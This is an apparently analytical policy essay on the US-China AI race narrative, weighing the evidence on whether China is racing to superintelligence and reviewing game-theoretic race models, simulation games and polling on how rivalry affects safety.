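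In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". It linked to a five-point plan for doing so. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth later ordered that AI be put into a range of military systems. His order, quoted by Arbel and Tokson, said "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Armies would normally want a system to be dependable before they used it, but Hegseth accepted unreliability in order to move faster. JIIA's *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), a commentary from a Japanese research institute, replied that the arms race may be "a race to see who loses control first".

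In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) were early to separate the risks of a race from the risks of talking about one. A race could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to neglect safety, and talk of a race could help to start one.

The assurance game described earlier, in which a state holds back only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will too, shows how this could happen. Suppose both governments put the chance at 75 per cent, and then a year of speeches about winning lowers it to 60. Both now race, although neither has changed its aims or its technology. In a prisoner's dilemma the speeches make no difference, because both states would race anyway. The warning is therefore most persuasive to people who already think that the dangers of AI give each country a selfish reason to hold back.

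There is some evidence that talk of a race affects Chinese debate. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the White House published its Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. Rendall and colleagues think that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold.

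One conversation is weak evidence, and the broader claim is hard to test because it is hard to tell whether talk of a race caused the race or correctly predicted it. The US government also did much more than talk, and Chinese leaders probably learned more about American intentions from the chip controls of October 2022 than from any speech.

Timing is also a problem for the critics' argument. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh still described the story of a race for global dominance as largely "a fiction", in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). If he was right, seven years of race talk since his first warning had not drawn China into the race. It is hard to argue both that the race is still imaginary and that describing it is a powerful way to create it, although such talk might work slowly or only in combination with other events.

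### Who gains from the story

In the same passage, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that many prominent promoters of the race story stood to benefit from it directly. He set out the evidence with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim in *When the Chips are Down* (2026). Liu described their findings in Transformer, an online publication about AI policy that Hashim edits. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, has kept a timeline of arms race rhetoric since 2017. It focuses on how companies invoked China to oppose antitrust action and privacy rules and to seek public money for AI.

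Liu's article includes these examples.

| Year | Who | How they invoked China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Restrictions would put America behind Chinese firms | Freedom to develop technologies such as facial recognition |
| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | A Californian safety bill would let China take the lead | The bill's defeat |
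| 2024 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Democracies had to stay ahead of authoritarian rivals | Limits on rivals' access to chips |
| 2025 | OpenAI | American AI had to prevail over Chinese AI | More data centres and looser copyright rules for training data |
| 2025 | Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Fewer limits on chip exports |

OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its 2025 submission to the White House, and at least once for every policy it proposed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar language in policy statements by Anthropic and Google. Anthropic and Nvidia both appealed to competition with China, but Anthropic wanted to restrict chip sales and Nvidia wanted to expand them.

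People have also argued against AI regulation by claiming both that China might have too little of it and that China had too much. Opponents of regulation often warn that China will race ahead while rules slow America down. In Senate hearings covered by *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, instead cautioned senators against copying the regulations that China already had.

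The financial interests are easy to document. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 while Wang was urging the government to spend more on military AI. Palantir, whose chief executive made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and by spring 2026 the fund reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres.

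It is much harder to establish what these people believed. When Zuckerberg testified in 2018, an Associated Press photographer captured his notes, which included a prepared answer to any question about breaking up Facebook, that it would strengthen Chinese companies. The notes prove that the company had prepared the argument for this purpose, but he may also have believed it. One intelligence official who looked into Altman's claim of a Chinese Manhattan Project concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to a *New Yorker* report that Liu cites. This is more damaging because it suggests that the claim lacked support, but it is still one official's opinion of Altman's motives. Aschenbrenner's fund proves little about his sincerity, since someone who truly expected an enormous build-out of data centres would also invest in it.

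Axios reported in January 2025 that senior officials under President Biden were "unusually blunt in private" about wanting to stop China from getting ahead. If the race had been only a cover story, they would more likely have played it down in private. Liu herself accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

The critics have interests as well. Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funded CSET and RAND. The foundation supports the centre where Liu is a resident journalist, as she discloses, and it helped pay for Scharre's article. It has funded work on both sides, so its funding is a poor guide to who is right. Nvidia also has a large stake in the sceptical view, because the case for keeping its chips out of China is much weaker if nobody there is racing to build AGI.

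### The view from middle powers

Describing AI as a race between two countries makes everyone else a spectator. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), an anthology from Cambridge University, collects essays by people who reject that role or the race frame itself. Verity Harding, who leads the project, was the first global head of policy at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The contributors also include Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, special envoys for the Paris summit, who therefore have their own record to defend.

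Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* quotes Harding's warning that in a race with no known finish line, "the only rule is 'don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up'". She recommends the Space Race as a better model, although American officials often use it to argue for winning. Washington and Moscow agreed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, two years before the first Moon landing, while they were still competing. It banned nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon.

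In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle argues that the leading AI companies are in something close to a zero-sum fight for customers, but that it is misleading to see their governments in the same way. She thinks the arms-race metaphor is particularly harmful to "middle powers", her term for developed and middle-income countries other than the United States and China, because it makes AI policy look like a choice of sides. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods consists of components, so no country can easily cut itself off. She wants governments to find out where they depend on a single foreign supplier, support open models, and use public purchasing and competition law to help domestic firms. Vietnam, for example, combines a national technology company and models for its own language with foreign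 partnerships.

Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, looks for cooperation that the focus on two countries hides. He and his colleagues studied 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the African Union, NATO and the G20. They expected rival blocs with incompatible plans, but found similar priorities, such as accountability for automated decisions, data protection and help for workers. Their methods differed. ASEAN, the South-East Asian association, wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the Asia-Pacific forum APEC emphasises official oversight. Turobov argues that governments can cooperate without identical rules if they judge each other's rules by whether they achieve the same purpose. The study is useful evidence that not every country has joined a camp. It is weaker evidence about the most dangerous systems, because governments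 can easily agree that AI should be accountable, and few of these bodies have any power over the companies that build it.

Other writers keep the language of a race but define the race differently. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting advanced AI to their governments and economies. This is close to Ding's theory. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends enough domestic capacity to keep a choice between American and Chinese suppliers, but not self-sufficiency. Späth, whose paper the Austrian defence ministry helped to produce, calls the realistic goal "managed dependency".

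Unlike the Cambridge authors, Späth thinks the contest between the United States and China is a real race in which coming first matters. He also thinks other countries can do well with models that are merely good enough, which they can get because freely available models have tended to catch up with the leaders within months. It is not obvious how both claims can be true. If followers keep catching up this fast, any American lead over China should also be brief. If the leading companies learn to protect their models, coming first will matter more, but middle powers will lose the cheap access that his advice depends on.

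### The realist reply

Realists can accept most of these facts and still expect a contest. British aircraft makers profited from rearmament in the 1930s, but Germany was in fact rearming. Wang's contracts justify checking his claims about China, but not assuming they are false. Pointing out a speaker's interests is most useful when the public cannot check the claim, as when a company cites secret or unpublished evidence of a rival's progress.

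Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, give the basic realist explanation for the investment, which is that AI could greatly increase a state's power. Hochberg has founded several semiconductor companies, so he has an interest too, but states were competing over technology long before AI companies existed to encourage them. In the eighteenth century, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of textile machinery to keep its industrial lead. Textile manufacturers lobbied for some of those laws, but rival governments wanted the machines regardless. The laws also failed to stop Samuel Slater, who left England in 1789 having memorized the design of a cotton-spinning machine and helped start the American textile industry.

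A realist can also use the comparison with electricity to argue that AI matters to the balance of power. A paper on international security from OpenAI argues that general-purpose technologies have often changed that balance more than particular weapons have. One example is the marine chronometer, a clock that let ships work out their longitude. Its makers intended it for trade, but it also extended the reach of European navies. Scharre's own figures for the industrial revolution support the same argument. In 1790 China had about a third of the world's manufacturing output and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent and China 6, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than four-fifths of the world's land. A state that dismissed AI because it was not a weapon could be making a serious mistake.

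Finally, structural realists would expect the two strongest states to watch each other closely whatever words they used. If officials stopped talking about an AI race, the United States and China would still disagree about Taiwan, and each would still worry about what the other could do with better technology. American officials were already talking about great-power competition in 2015, before most of the lobbying that Liu describes.

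This reply explains why the rivalry exists, but not why it takes the form it does. In a Bennett School of Public Policy summary of the Cambridge essays, the war historian Lawrence Freedman argues that domestic pressures can drive such competitions as much as real geopolitical need. Chip policy supports his argument. The balance of power between the two countries hardly changed in the three months before Washington reversed its halt to H20 sales, but Nvidia had lobbied hard and officials had changed their view of what winning meant.

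## Is China racing to build superintelligence?

Domestic pressure may explain much of American AI policy, but the case for hurrying depends on what China is doing. People who say that China is racing can mean different things. Some mean that it competes in AI, much as it does in cars and solar panels. Others mean that people in China are trying to build AGI. The strongest claim is that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence because it expects to dominate every rival permanently once it gets there. An American crash programme makes sense only if this last claim is true, or at least likely to become true soon.

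There is overwhelming evidence that China competes in AI, and good evidence that several Chinese companies want to build AGI. There is very little evidence that the state is racing to build superintelligence, though the evidence is less one-sided than it was in 2025.

### Competition and the AI+ Initiative

In March 2026 China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who contributed to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the previous plan. He found its language about "fierce international competition" strikingly similar to the White House's AI Action Plan. The armed forces are to prepare for "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and autonomous systems, according to the defence publisher Janes, but almost none of what the plan describes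 here requires AGI.

Chinese companies are not far behind American ones. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports a consensus among experts that China's best models trail America's by about half a year, though he admits that nobody has a solid way to measure the gap. Outsiders also can't compare models that companies haven't released.

The government's main AI policy aims to put the technology to use. The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the AI+ Initiative in August 2025 to speed up adoption in virtually every industry by 2035, according to the introduction to CSET's translation, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025). VandeHei describes the goal as integrating AI across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030, while CGTN's *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025) applies the 90 per cent more narrowly, to the adoption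 of smart devices. Liu, in Transformer, found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the policy.

Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports that Chinese planners now put the "penetration rate" of AI in key industries above 80 per cent, and that their next priorities include mining and disaster response. The figure presumably counts light use as well as heavy use, so it is a poor measure of how advanced Chinese AI is and better evidence of what the planners care about.

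### The companies that want AGI

The best evidence of a Chinese company's aims is a leaked transcript of a meeting in May 2026 between Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and potential investors. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), which software produced from an unpublished recording without distinguishing between speakers. But an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the contents to a Chinese newspaper (Yao 姚, 2026, *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*), and Bloomberg Law had also reported in May that Liang restated his AGI goal to investors. The transcript is probably genuine, though individual figures may be wrong.

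Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had one aim, AGI, and that its products were by-products. According to ifeng Tech's (凤凰网科技) digest of the transcript, *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he planned to start with AI agents, then move to models that keep learning after training, then models that develop their own successors, and finally robots. The third step is close to what Aschenbrenner calls an intelligence explosion. Liang put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the United States, a larger gap than VandeHei's experts saw, and said it was trying to catch up with a twentieth of the computing power.

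Other companies have similar ambitions. The heads of Zhipu and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), a collection of interviews with specialists, Chorzempa adds Moonshot to the list, but calls himself an outlier for taking these aims so seriously. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. One exception is Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who in September 2025 called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the goal.

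Chinese researchers do not always mean the same thing by AGI as Americans do. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. She suspects each country imagines a kind of AGI that suits what it already has, which is robots in China and chips in the United States.

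None of this means that the companies are serving a state bid for dominance. Liang said that DeepSeek would publish even its strongest model for anyone to use. Lin (林, 2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*, reports that he also argued that history would cast aside anyone who tried to keep the benefits of AI to themselves. He may change his mind, or the government may overrule him. But if the government expected the next model to decide the balance of power, it would be unlikely to let a company give that model away.

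### One Chinese phrase, several translations

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *Tongyong* means "general" in the sense of "general-purpose", so the phrase can refer either to a machine that matches people at most cognitive work or to AI with many uses. English has separate terms for these, so a translator has to choose between them.

The five-year plan uses the phrase once in its section on algorithms, in a short clause. Translators have given it noticeably different meanings.

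| Source | How it renders the clause |
|---|---|
| Trivium China, a consultancy | "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" |
| Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's forum | "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI" |
| EUCLERA, an EU-linked translation project | "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" |
| A headline on a discussion forum | "China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan" |

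EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, adds the word "actively", which makes the government sound keener than it does in the original. The Chinese sentence is reproduced in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a headline that presents a promise to explore as a commitment to build.

Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the plan's mention of AGI the first explicit one in a major national policy document. It reads the word "explore" as a hedge by officials who are not convinced that ever-larger models are the only route. Costigan points out that the government's 2026 work report did not mention AGI, which suggests that the interest is long-term but not urgent.

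The ambiguity does not prove that officials mean something modest, because Liang uses the same Chinese term for his much more ambitious goal. Official interest also predates the plan. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* found the phrase in an April 2023 summary of a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group. When the Politburo devoted a session to AI two years later, however, Xi Jinping asked for AI to be "strongly oriented toward applications", according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, Helen Toner of CSET wrote that she noticed no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the official account.

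Chinese analysts could make the opposite mistake about the United States. Since Trump began calling AI in general "super intelligence", searching White House documents for that term has revealed little about American plans.

### Is the state racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction" makes the fullest case against the idea that states are racing. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that China's government does not describe AI in those terms. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the race narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He adds, in a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

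In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They write that most influential advisers doubted AGI was imminent and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. The leadership had not made AGI a national target, and wanted AI to help the economy move away from low-cost exports.

The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American think tank, offers a strong rival interpretation. It argues that Beijing and several provinces have written AGI into local programmes since 2020, and that the party wants both frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption, and regards each as helping the other. This is a useful reminder that a government interested in factories can also be interested in AGI. But the think tank also treats the AI+ targets as linked to AGI, which is hard to reconcile with targets for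 smart devices. A government can also pursue breakthroughs without expecting one of them to bring permanent dominance.

The allocation of chips is better evidence of a race than wording is, because a state-led sprint would need to concentrate them. Liu reports no concerted move to concentrate chips. The five-year plan does provide for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters and for nationwide scheduling of computing power. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium says the scheduling is meant to send work to underused data centres, after local governments built too many without checking demand. Spreading work this way is almost the reverse of concentrating chips on one project, although a national scheduling system would make it easier to concentrate them later.

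USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) notes that the government has also pressed laboratories to use Chinese hardware. The slower chips hold the laboratories back now in return for independence from foreign suppliers later, a trade-off that makes sense in a long competition but little sense in a sprint.

The gap in spending also suggests that China is not racing to build superintelligence, though the gap has narrowed. Liu compared the roughly $2 billion Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. A month or so later, DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7 billion. Lin reports that a national AI fund took part, but Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, more than any other investor. Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud computing and AI, and the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for the whole AI industry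 over five years. But American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and most of the Chinese money is for ordinary commercial use.

Official secrecy makes all of this less certain. Reuters reported in 2025 that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. A secret military programme would not appear in a five-year plan, just as the Manhattan Project did not appear in American budgets. But secrecy is not itself evidence of a programme, since a government might also keep its experts at home for fear that they would be arrested or poached.

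The newest official statement came in November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Two months earlier, Beijing had dismissed such talk from Silicon Valley as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Aschenbrenner predicted that Chinese leaders would race in earnest once they understood superintelligence. The *Qiushi* article is some evidence that the idea has reached them, but it presents an intelligence explosion as a danger and does not mention any advantage to getting there first.

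### Why realists look at capability

A realist might regard most of this evidence as irrelevant. Mearsheimer thinks no state can be sure of another's intentions. Intentions can also change overnight, while power stations and chip factories take years to build, so a prudent government plans around what a rival could do. Chinese leaders' present preference for smart factories would not protect anyone if they later decided that superintelligence mattered most.

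The physicist Steve Hsu's 2024 description of China, which Gwern summarises in the comment reproduced by Obsolete, fits this argument well. Hsu, who had long been hawkish about China, found no Chinese Manhattan Project and no interest in an AI arms race. But he found quiet confidence that China could catch up within a few years if anything important happened, and a scientific system capable of superb follow-up work once the government gave clear orders.

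A shortage of chips seems to be a bigger obstacle to China taking the lead than to its copying a known advance. If DeepSeek really has the equivalent of 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, as Liang said, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026 took less computing than that. But during those five months DeepSeek would have no chips left to serve customers or to run the experiments that laboratories use to find better algorithms. China does have an advantage in electricity, though. VandeHei cites an estimate that it will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years.

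The realist argument that states cannot know each other's intentions is a good reason to watch China's capabilities and not to rely on its restraint. But it does not support the claim that China is racing now, because that is a claim about intentions. Anyone who thinks intentions are unknowable has to give up that claim along with the reassuring ones. The argument from capabilities also applies whether or not the rival has done anything, so it would have justified an American race at any time in the past decade.

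### The missile gap

The missile gap is the best-known warning against judging a rival by its potential. In the late 1950s, some American intelligence estimates projected that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Fear of a gap helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency in 1960, but satellite photographs later showed that the supposed Soviet lead did not exist.

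The analysts had started from a real Soviet capability. They had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build, then assumed that Soviet leaders would build that many. Soviet leaders had instead decided to wait for a better missile, while Nikita Khrushchev boasted about production to hide how few missiles he had. When American spy planes failed to find launch sites, some officials concluded that the sites were well hidden.

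Each of these mistakes could recur with AI. China could buy more chips than it does, Chinese founders have reasons to impress investors, and observers may be tempted to treat the lack of a visible AGI project as a sign of secrecy. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress in AI. It warns that a government that wrongly believes it is in an arms race could take risks that make catastrophe more likely.

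Intelligence agencies have also underestimated rivals. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the CIA estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. The lesson of the missile gap is therefore to keep looking for evidence of what a rival has decided, rather than to assume that rivals are always weaker than they seem.

### What would settle the matter

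A state race to superintelligence would be hard to run without leaving traces, some of them outside the government's control. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests tracking chip smuggling and data centres' electricity use, and keeping lists of the most important Chinese organisations and researchers. A halt in publishing can also be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and inferred that they were working on a bomb.

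| Possible sign | Public evidence in early December 2026 | Other explanations if it appears |
|---|---|---|
| The state assigns a large share of the best chips to one developer | National scheduling, but no such assignment | A rescue of a struggling company |
| Builders start work on an ultra-large cluster | Feasibility studies | Ordinary demand from industry |
| The government orders companies to keep their best models secret | Leading companies still publish strong models | Fear of misuse by criminals |
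| Prominent researchers stop publishing and travelling | Advice against travel to the United States | Fear of arrests or poaching |
| A national AGI project gets its own leader, budget and deadline | None | Few |

A sign that China is racing to build superintelligence is stronger evidence if it would rarely appear without a race. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 per cent chance that the Chinese state is racing. A very large computing cluster might have an 80 per cent chance of appearing with a race and a 40 per cent chance without one, so seeing one should raise the estimate only to about 18 per cent. An order to keep the best models secret might have a 70 per cent chance with a race and a 10 per cent chance without one, so it should raise the estimate to about 44 per cent. Seeing both should raise it to about 61 per cent, if neither makes the other more likely for reasons unrelated to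 a race.

If both signs were absent, the estimate would fall to about 1 per cent. This assumes China could not easily hide such signs, and an analyst who thinks it could should stay closer to 10 per cent.

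## Does rivalry make AI development less safe?

American developers could neglect safety for fear of China even if the Chinese state isn't racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues warn that trying to reach AGI first could set off a race to the bottom in safety practices and regulation. Testing this claim requires knowing whether the same people, with the same technology but no rival, would be more careful. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers have built mathematical models and run role-playing games. Pollsters have also asked the public, and several recent political fights show what happens when someone cites competition with China to oppose a safety rule.

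### What the race models show

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *m*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

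If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, all the teams choose the same level of safety, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*m*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to that team, because the AI works with probability *s* whoever wins, and the team's own success is worth *e* more to it than a rival's. The team therefore gains *dse*/*m* by lowering its safety. The chance of disaster also rises by *d* if the team wins, which is an expected loss of *d*/*n*. Teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = *m*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1.

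When *m* and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 in a two-team race and 0.2 in a five-team race. The table keeps *m* at 1 and adds the two cases Armstrong and his co-authors solve in which teams have more information.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety if nobody knows any capability | Disaster risk if nobody knows | Disaster risk if each knows its own | Disaster risk if everyone knows everything |
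|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity both raise the risk, while a larger *m* lowers it by making skill matter more than haste. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a team that knows a rival is close has to take risks to stay ahead. This complicates Kreps's case for letting rivals see more of each other's progress, although with enmity at 0.5, full openness is at least safer than each side knowing only its own strength.

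The full-information case also quantifies the claim that a lead allows a team to be safer. The leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, *e*, again up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.25, its safety is 0.25 when enmity is 1, and 0.5 when enmity is 0.5. Halving enmity therefore raises safety as much as doubling the lead, a result that advocates of primacy seldom mention.

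In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe suggest that a small lead over a very hostile rival may be more dangerous than no lead at all. In their model, two states choose when to deploy a risky technology, and either can wait until it understands the technology better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is weak, that state does not deploy a risky version unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly close, it deploys a risky version while still behind, and the risk to both falls if it catches up.

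They also find that making a technology safer may not reduce the danger, and can even increase it, because states respond by using the technology more boldly. Suppose a government would hold back a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster but would deploy one with a 10 per cent chance. Research that halves the risk from 20 to 10 per cent then raises the chance of disaster from zero to 10 per cent. Cutting the risk to 1 per cent would still leave the world in slightly more danger than waiting, though the government would have the benefits of the system. Better alignment methods could therefore bring deployment forward. This is not an argument against safety research, since the government might have deployed the system anyway.

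*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) at RAND, models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. If the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of haste, both are likely to accelerate. If the perceived risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a harsher game, in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other although both would grow faster by cooperating. Repeating this game makes matters worse, whereas repetition favoured restraint in the simple dilemma described earlier. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that build up for everyone, such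 as misalignment.

These models can show which conditions make a race more dangerous, but they can't show that rivalry makes real developers careless, because they assume that taking care slows developers down. Armstrong and his co-authors subtract safety from a team's score, and Abraham and her co-authors define acceleration as taking less care. Where safety work also improves a product, for instance by making it follow instructions, the trade-off and the predicted danger both shrink. The RAND study also assumes that governments, not companies, decide how fast to go, which poorly describes the United States so far.

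### Forty-three simulated races

In role-playing games, people make the decisions that a model assumes. Players of Intelligence Rising, which began in 2018 as a free-form exercise, act as governments and technology companies trying to develop AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total.

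In the games, a race usually developed between the companies. Players running the companies tended to stress safety to governments but give it a lower priority in private. Companies generally sided with their own country, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Theft of models or algorithms was one of the most common events. Cutting the supply of chips slowed AI development but did not stop it, and it made the situation less stable.

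Players found it difficult to cooperate, and usually did so only when a government partnered with companies or nationalised them. Deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down and work on safety. But the games that ended well almost always involved coordination between competitors. The experience also made the facilitators much more worried about a war over AI, and more willing to accept China "winning" if an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

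The results are based on what three senior facilitators recalled in structured interviews with a specialist, so words such as "often" and "generally" reflect their memories rather than a count of games. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and its rules put players in something like a race from the start, so it is unsurprising that they raced. Players also know that nobody will die if they are reckless, and a student playing the head of a company has no customers, shareholders or prosecutors to worry about.

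The games lack a comparison group. If organisers ran the same scenario many times and told half the groups that their foreign rival had fallen years behind, they could measure whether the companies in those groups spent more on safety. Until somebody does this, the games are most useful for suggesting how an agreement might fail. They also lend some support to the idea that companies competing with each other neglect safety even before their governments become hostile.

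### What the public will accept

Politicians who say that safety rules would help China presumably think this will persuade voters. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested a similar message in a June 2018 YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults, reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). A randomly chosen control group read a short text about American and Chinese competition in AI. Three other groups read the text with an added message, which appealed to national pride, the danger of an arms race or a common humanity. Everyone then rated their agreement with two statements, that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and that it should work with China to avoid an arms race, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

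On average, respondents weakly agreed with both, and support for one policy was almost unrelated to support for the other (a correlation of −0.05). The messages did little to change these views. This is decent evidence that a single paragraph about a race does not make Americans hostile to cooperation. It is weaker evidence about the effect of hearing the message for years from a president they trust. The survey also took place more than four years before ChatGPT appeared.

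More recent polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower development in return for safety. In spring 2025, Gallup and Eric Schmidt's SCSP found that 80 per cent of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. SCSP wants the United States to win the competition, so it had no obvious reason to look for this result.

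The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, released a poll of Republican voters in May 2026. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that 79 per cent wanted the government to test models before release, and 87 per cent wanted it to have the power to block any that threatened national security. The mention of national security may explain why the stronger power was more popular. If so, security language can help the case for regulation as well as hurt it.

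These figures make it hard to blame public opinion for weak rules, although answering a poll commits people to nothing and few choose a candidate because of a view about AI testing. If the China argument affects policy, it probably does so by persuading a fairly small number of officials.

### The China argument in three policy fights

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, points out that the argument for deregulating AI to stay ahead of rivals depends on three assumptions. Moving faster without rules must produce a lasting lead, the rules must slow developers considerably, and the lead must add more to national security than the missing rules would have. Abiri disputes all three. On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. On the second, he cites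 research on environmental regulation, which has generally found only small effects on competitiveness.

His doubts about a lasting lead are well founded, though a gap in test scores can also close because the tests have become too easy. The environmental comparison is weaker, because a carmaker can adapt to an emissions standard over several years, while an AI company that waits three months may find its model out of date. His third argument is the strongest, because advocates of deregulation rarely compare the value of a few months' lead with the danger of releasing an unsafe model.

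Whether the argument changes what governments do is a separate question, and the outcomes have been mixed.

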